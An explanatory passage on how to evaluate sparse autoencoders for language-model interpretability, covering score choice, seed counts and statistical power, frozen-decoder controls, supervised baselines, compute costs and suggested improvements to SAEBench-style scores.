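With $r = 0.45$ and $u = 1/3$, this correlation is about 0.17, too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 30 SAEs. The 13 Gemma Scope SAEs may be similar enough for this to apply, since they share a design and a layer. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used a much wider range of L0 than most comparisons do, so their figure of 0.298 may overstate how well autointerp predicts steering when two SAEs are similar.

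Autointerp and steering scores may be only weakly related. Autointerp doesn't use the decoder, while steering shifts the model's activations along a decoder direction. The scores can correlate only to the extent that training tends to produce a good encoder and a good decoder together.

Results for individual latents support this explanation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the latents most strongly associated with each task on one set of prompts and steered with them on another. The median association was about 130 to 400 times as large as the median steering effect, and 21% to 50% of latents had associations and steering effects with opposite signs, depending on the setting. When the signs are opposite, strengthening a latent that normally accompanies an answer makes that answer less likely.

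Other properties of a latent may predict its behaviour better. On GPT-2 small, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) predicted how stable a latent's steering would be. The rank correlation was 0.52 using geometric measures, but only 0.12 using how often the latent fires. Among SAEBench's scores, RAVEL would be a more natural candidate than autointerp for predicting steering, because it also involves intervening on the model, but Wang and colleagues tested only autointerp.

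## How to run an evaluation that supports its claim

Researchers should decide what they want to claim about a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before they choose how to score it. For example, a good autointerp score only weakly predicts steering, so a researcher who claims that her SAE steers better has to test steering.

### State the claim and choose scores for it

"This SAE is better" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

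| Claim | Suitable scores | What the scores leave open |
|---|---|---|
| It reconstructs better | Explained variance and loss recovered | Whether its latents match the model's features |
| Its latents detect concepts better | sae-probes, sparse probing | Whether its decoder directions are right |
| It isolates concepts better | RAVEL, absorption | Whether this holds beyond a few kinds of fact and a spelling task |
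| It recovers true features better | GT-MCC and GT-F1 on several synthetic models | Whether real models resemble the synthetic ones |
| It is more useful for a task | Performance on that task | Whether it helps with other tasks |

She should also choose one main score, and one setting for it, before she sees any results. Chanin compared his Matryoshka variants on 34 scores. Two equally good designs would differ significantly at the 5% level on an average of 34 × 0.05 = 1.7 of those scores. If she needs five main scores, she can test each at the 1% level, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less.

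### Fix the other settings in advance

The SAEs being compared need the same L0, dictionary size, training data and number of training steps, because differences in any of these can change a score even if the designs are equally good. L0 needs the most care, since many scores depend on it and the wrong value can reward the wrong features. *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the documentation for the SAEBench software, recommends testing several values of L0 and training directly comparable baselines alongside the new design. The baselines also need as much tuning as the new design. SAEBench's early result on ReLU SAEs reversed once its developers had trained those SAEs properly.

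Training settings can reverse a ranking even on a standard benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs were the best design on SynthSAEBench. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with the settings from their own synthetic test, Matryoshka SAEs came last of four. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.309 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.644 for TopK SAEs. With 100, it was 0.375 and 0.825. The two teams also measured recovery differently. A researcher who chose her settings after seeing the results could have supported either ranking.

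The scoring software has to stay the same too. SAE Bench advises using one batch size for all the SAEs in a comparison, because some steps, such as training a mask, can give slightly different results otherwise. Its developers also keep a frozen copy of the code, with exact library versions, for reproducing the results in their paper. Chanin found that RAVEL crashed with a newer version of one of these libraries until he patched the code. An update that shifted every score by 0.01 would be harder to notice than a crash, so it is safer to score the old and new SAEs together than to compare a new SAE with published numbers.

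### Train each design with enough seeds

A small difference between SAEs can take more than three training runs to establish. In Korznikov and colleagues' single-latent probing results, fully trained BatchTopK SAEs averaged 0.721 (standard deviation 0.026), and SAEs with a frozen random decoder averaged 0.692 (standard deviation 0.014). Each average came from three seeds, and the difference of 0.029 was not statistically significant.

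The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two designs whose scores have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, a researcher needs about this many training seeds per design:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level and $1-\beta$ is the power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, so

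$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.026^2 + 0.014^2)}{0.029^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.000872}{0.000841} \approx 8.1$$

That rounds up to nine seeds per design. With three seeds, the power is only about 23%, or about 38% for the one-sided test that Korznikov and colleagues used, so they would probably have missed the difference even if it were real.

The formula assumes that the training runs are independent, that their scores are roughly normally distributed, and that the standard deviations are known. A t-test, which estimates the standard deviations from the data, needs about ten seeds instead of nine. The larger problem is that three runs give a poor estimate of the true standard deviation, which could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. If both standard deviations were 1.5 times as large as estimated, $n$ would be 19. Korznikov and colleagues also call the ± values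 in their tables standard errors in one place and standard deviations elsewhere. If they are standard errors, the researcher would need about 25 seeds.

The observed difference is just as uncertain, so a researcher planning a study should set $\Delta$ to the smallest difference she cares about. With the same standard deviations, she would need 18 seeds per design to detect a difference of 0.02 and 69 to detect 0.01.

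Claiming that two designs match requires a separate sample-size calculation. With an equivalence margin of 0.02, 80% power requires about 19 seeds per design, even if the true difference is zero.

### Why more scoring runs are not enough

Scoring an SAE takes minutes and training one takes hours, so it is tempting to train three SAEs and score each of them many times. But that only reduces the noise from scoring. If a researcher trains $n$ SAEs of one design and scores each $e$ times, the variance of her average is

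$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{n\,e}$$

Using more evaluation seeds reduces only the evaluation noise. Chanin measured evaluation noise of 0.009 for single-latent probing on a different SAE for the same layer. If the noise is the same here, and the total of 0.026 includes it, the variation from training is √(0.026² − 0.009²) ≈ 0.024.

| Design | Standard error of the average |
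|---|---|
| 3 SAEs, each scored once | 0.0150 |
| 3 SAEs, each scored 3 times | 0.0144 |
| 3 SAEs, each scored without limit | 0.0141 |
| 9 SAEs, each scored once | 0.0087 |

Korznikov and colleagues don't say whether they changed the evaluation seed between runs. If they didn't, the part due to training is closer to the full 0.026, and scoring again would help even less.

Evaluation seeds are the right ones to add when the claim is about particular SAEs. An engineer choosing between two downloaded SAEs, for example, doesn't need to know how other training runs would have turned out.

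### When pairing helps

If two designs start from the same initial weights and train on the same data in the same order, a researcher can compare them seed by seed. The variance of the difference is then $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired runs. With $\rho = 0.5$, a paired t-test would need about seven seeds per design in the probing example instead of ten. Korznikov and colleagues matched initial weights and data order, but they don't report the correlation, and pairing doesn't help if it is near zero.

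Pairing by dataset tests whether an advantage would extend to other concepts. Some concepts are much easier to detect than others, so high accuracy on an easy one is weak evidence that an SAE is good. Suppose each SAE's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.12 across 113 datasets, and the two SAEs' accuracies have a correlation of 0.95. Treating their results as unrelated gives the mean difference a standard error of 0.12 × √(2/113) ≈ 0.016. Subtracting one SAE's accuracy from the other's on each dataset removes most of the variation in difficulty and reduces the standard error to 0.12 × √(2 × 0.05/113) ≈ 0.0036.

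Comparing two SAEs on the same 113 datasets makes small differences between them much easier to detect, but it doesn't reduce the effect of luck in training, since a lucky run can improve results on all the datasets at once. To support a claim about SAE designs, a researcher should average the differences across datasets for each training seed and treat each seed's average as one data point. Related datasets also shouldn't count as independent. The 35 tasks in the original sparse probing test come from only five sources, so they provide less evidence about how an SAE would perform on new concepts than 35 unrelated tasks would.

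### Add controls and a simple baseline

Control SAEs show what a poor dictionary can score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend a four-step checklist for anyone who wants to argue from standard scores that a new SAE has learned meaningful features:

1. Train three frozen controls on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. The Frozen Decoder SAE gets covariance-matched random directions, and the Frozen Encoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder SAEs get isotropic ones.
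2. Score the controls on every test used in the argument.
3. Use several seeds where feasible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each score separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

The Soft-Frozen control is the hardest to interpret, because its directions can still move some way towards real features. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 makes the control more clearly random, since the highest similarity a latent can reach with a typical feature drops from about 0.68 to about 0.41. When Korznikov and colleagues made this change, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, and the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, below the trained SAE's 0.720. Running both versions would show how much of the control's score depends on its directions' freedom to move.

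A shuffled decoder is worth adding as a control because it requires no training. If shuffling the decoder directions doesn't lower a score, that score can't support a claim about those directions.

A simple supervised baseline shows what researchers could achieve without an SAE. For detection, the baseline can be a logistic regression on the raw activations, with access to the same tokens as the SAE probe. The *sae-probes* package runs baseline probes through the same interface as its SAE tests, so including a baseline adds little work.

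Readers can interpret an SAE's score by comparing it with both the control and the baseline. Suppose the frozen control scores 0.692, the trained SAE 0.721 and a supervised probe 0.95. Training has then closed about 11% of the gap between the control and the probe (0.029 of 0.258). Readers who see only the 0.721 can't tell that it is close to the control and far from the probe.

### Report every setting and limit the conclusion

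Researchers should report every value of $k$ or $N$ they ran. If two designs were equally good and a score had seven independent settings, the chance of a significant difference at the 5% level in at least one setting would be 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%. The actual risk is lower because real settings are correlated, but SCR's ranking of designs can still reverse between top-10 and top-500.

Results for each dataset matter because an average can hide where an improvement comes from. An average gain of 0.02 over five datasets could be 0.02 on each, or 0.10 on one and nothing on the rest. The second pattern might come from a quirk of that one dataset.

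Confidence intervals are more informative than a list of significant differences because they show which effects the data can't rule out. In the worked example, a careful conclusion would be that trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.029 higher on single-latent probing than SAEs with frozen random decoders (95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.08), on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. These data don't justify claiming either that the two match or that training helps. Claims about other layers, other models or "SAE quality" would need further evidence.

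### What the audit and the checklist each miss

Korznikov and colleagues' checklist tests an SAE, whereas Chanin's audit tests the scores against five properties he expects of a good score. The most important is that the score tracks true quality wherever researchers can compute that quality. A score could rise during training, change little with the seed, separate SAEs clearly and rank them consistently, and still be higher for SAEs that learn the wrong features. Mean squared error is close to being such a score. It ranked Chanin's four Matryoshka variants identically on all three training seeds, but SAEs on synthetic data can reconstruct well while missing most of the true features.

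Chanin advises researchers to report reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, RAVEL's disentanglement score and autointerp by default. He advises against SCR, TPP and RAVEL's separate cause and isolation scores.

Dropping SCR and TPP as main evidence is sensible, because SCR ranks a perfect synthetic SAE below many trained ones even at its standard setting, and TPP is very noisy at its own. But they are two of the few tests that depend on the decoder, and the main alternative, RAVEL, has data only for Gemma-2-2B. On a Llama model, reconstruction is therefore the only test in Chanin's default list that can catch an error in the decoder, and it can't show whether a direction stands for one concept. A researcher who needs to test that might still run SCR at several values of $N$, along with a shuffled decoder, and treat the result as exploratory.

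Researchers should report RAVEL's cause and isolation scores next to their average, the disentanglement score, even though they are too noisy to rank SAEs. A disentanglement score of 0.5 can mean that the edit changed nothing or that it changed everything, and only the cause and isolation scores distinguish the two cases.

Under both the audit and the checklist, neither a high score nor a single training run is enough, and scores need separate interpretation. But neither specifies how many training seeds a comparison needs, and the checklist's "where feasible" would allow just one. The checklist also doesn't require checking that the tests themselves are valid, and an SAE that beats a frozen control could still be worse than another trained SAE. The audit recommends scores but doesn't require frozen controls for each new design. Neither includes a supervised baseline or a practical task,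 so an SAE could do well on both and still be no use to an engineer.

### What it costs

Chanin ran his experiments on one H100, a data-centre graphics card, at a time. His approximate figures are:

| Work | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Training 4 SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each | 48 |
| Training 12 Matryoshka SAEs on 300 million tokens each | 36 |
| Training 35 SAEs on synthetic data | under 20 |
| Scoring 4 public SAEs five times each | 40 |
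| Scoring the checkpoints of all 16 trained SAEs | 500–650 |
| Running the synthetic tests | 60 |

This adds up to about 700 to 850 hours, most of it for the 244 checkpoints, which took two to three hours each. He estimates that the whole project, including exploratory runs, took two to three times as much. A researcher who only wants to compare finished SAEs can skip the checkpoints.

Training would take most of her time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE on an A100, an older data-centre card. At that rate, nine seeds for each of two designs would take 18 × 12 = 216 hours, compared with 72 hours for three seeds each. SAE Bench reports that sparse probing takes three minutes per SAE after 15 minutes of preparation, for a smaller SAE on a consumer card. Based on those timings, scoring all 18 would take little more than an hour.

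She can reduce training time by giving more seeds to the design with the noisier scores. In the worked example, ten trained SAEs and five frozen ones give about the same power as nine of each and save 36 hours. She can also spread the seeds over several values of L0 to cover the recommended range of sparsity without extra runs. Three seeds at each of three values make nine runs per design, and if the difference and the noise are similar at all three values, the average difference is about as precise as with nine seeds at one value.

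### How to improve the scores

Chanin suggests three improvements: more and more varied datasets, more reliable probes, and a reproducible choice of latents.

sae-probes already includes the first two. On the larger Gemma Scope SAE, its evaluation noise at $k = 1$ is 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the original sparse probing test. Increasing the number of tasks from 35 to 113 should reduce noise by a factor of only √(113/35) ≈ 1.8 if the tasks are independent and equally noisy. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from better probe fitting, although Chanin didn't test the two changes separately. Running the cross-validated probe on the original 35 tasks would show how much each contributes.

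Fitting probes until they converge might also help SCR and TPP, whose probes depend on the batch size. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty has no false minima where training can get stuck, so a solver that converges should reach essentially the same probe whatever the batch size or seed. This would remove one source of error, but it wouldn't fix the problem of switching off a fixed number of latents.

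For autointerp, scoring the same latent indices in every run works only when rescoring one SAE, because latent 5 in one SAE is unrelated to latent 5 in another. Evaluators can instead sample equal numbers of latents from each range of firing frequency, or score every latent. Chanin's noise study spent about $30 on autointerp for at least 20 runs of 1,000 latents, so scoring all 16,000 latents of a small SAE should cost less than $25. Scoring every latent would eliminate the noise from sampling latents, but not the noise from the judge.

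More tests also need to use the encoder and the decoder together. A test could use sae-probes to find the latent that best detects a concept, then switch that latent off and check whether a separate probe on the model's activations can no longer detect that concept but still detects the others. This would check the decoder on 113 varied datasets. Chanin also notes that a score that tracks GT-F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times, would be valuable because most current scores track GT-MCC better. Before anyone relies on a new test, its developers should show that it gives low scores to shuffled and frozen decoders and a top score to a perfect synthetic SAE.

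It is unclear whether SAEBench's maintainers have changed anything in response to the audit. Chanin still advises against SCR and TPP in his abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and no public reply from them is known. Version 0.6.0 of the software, available in early May 2026 before the audit came out, lists both scores without a warning. When the audit appeared, the online guide by Karvonen and colleagues had not been updated since March 2025.
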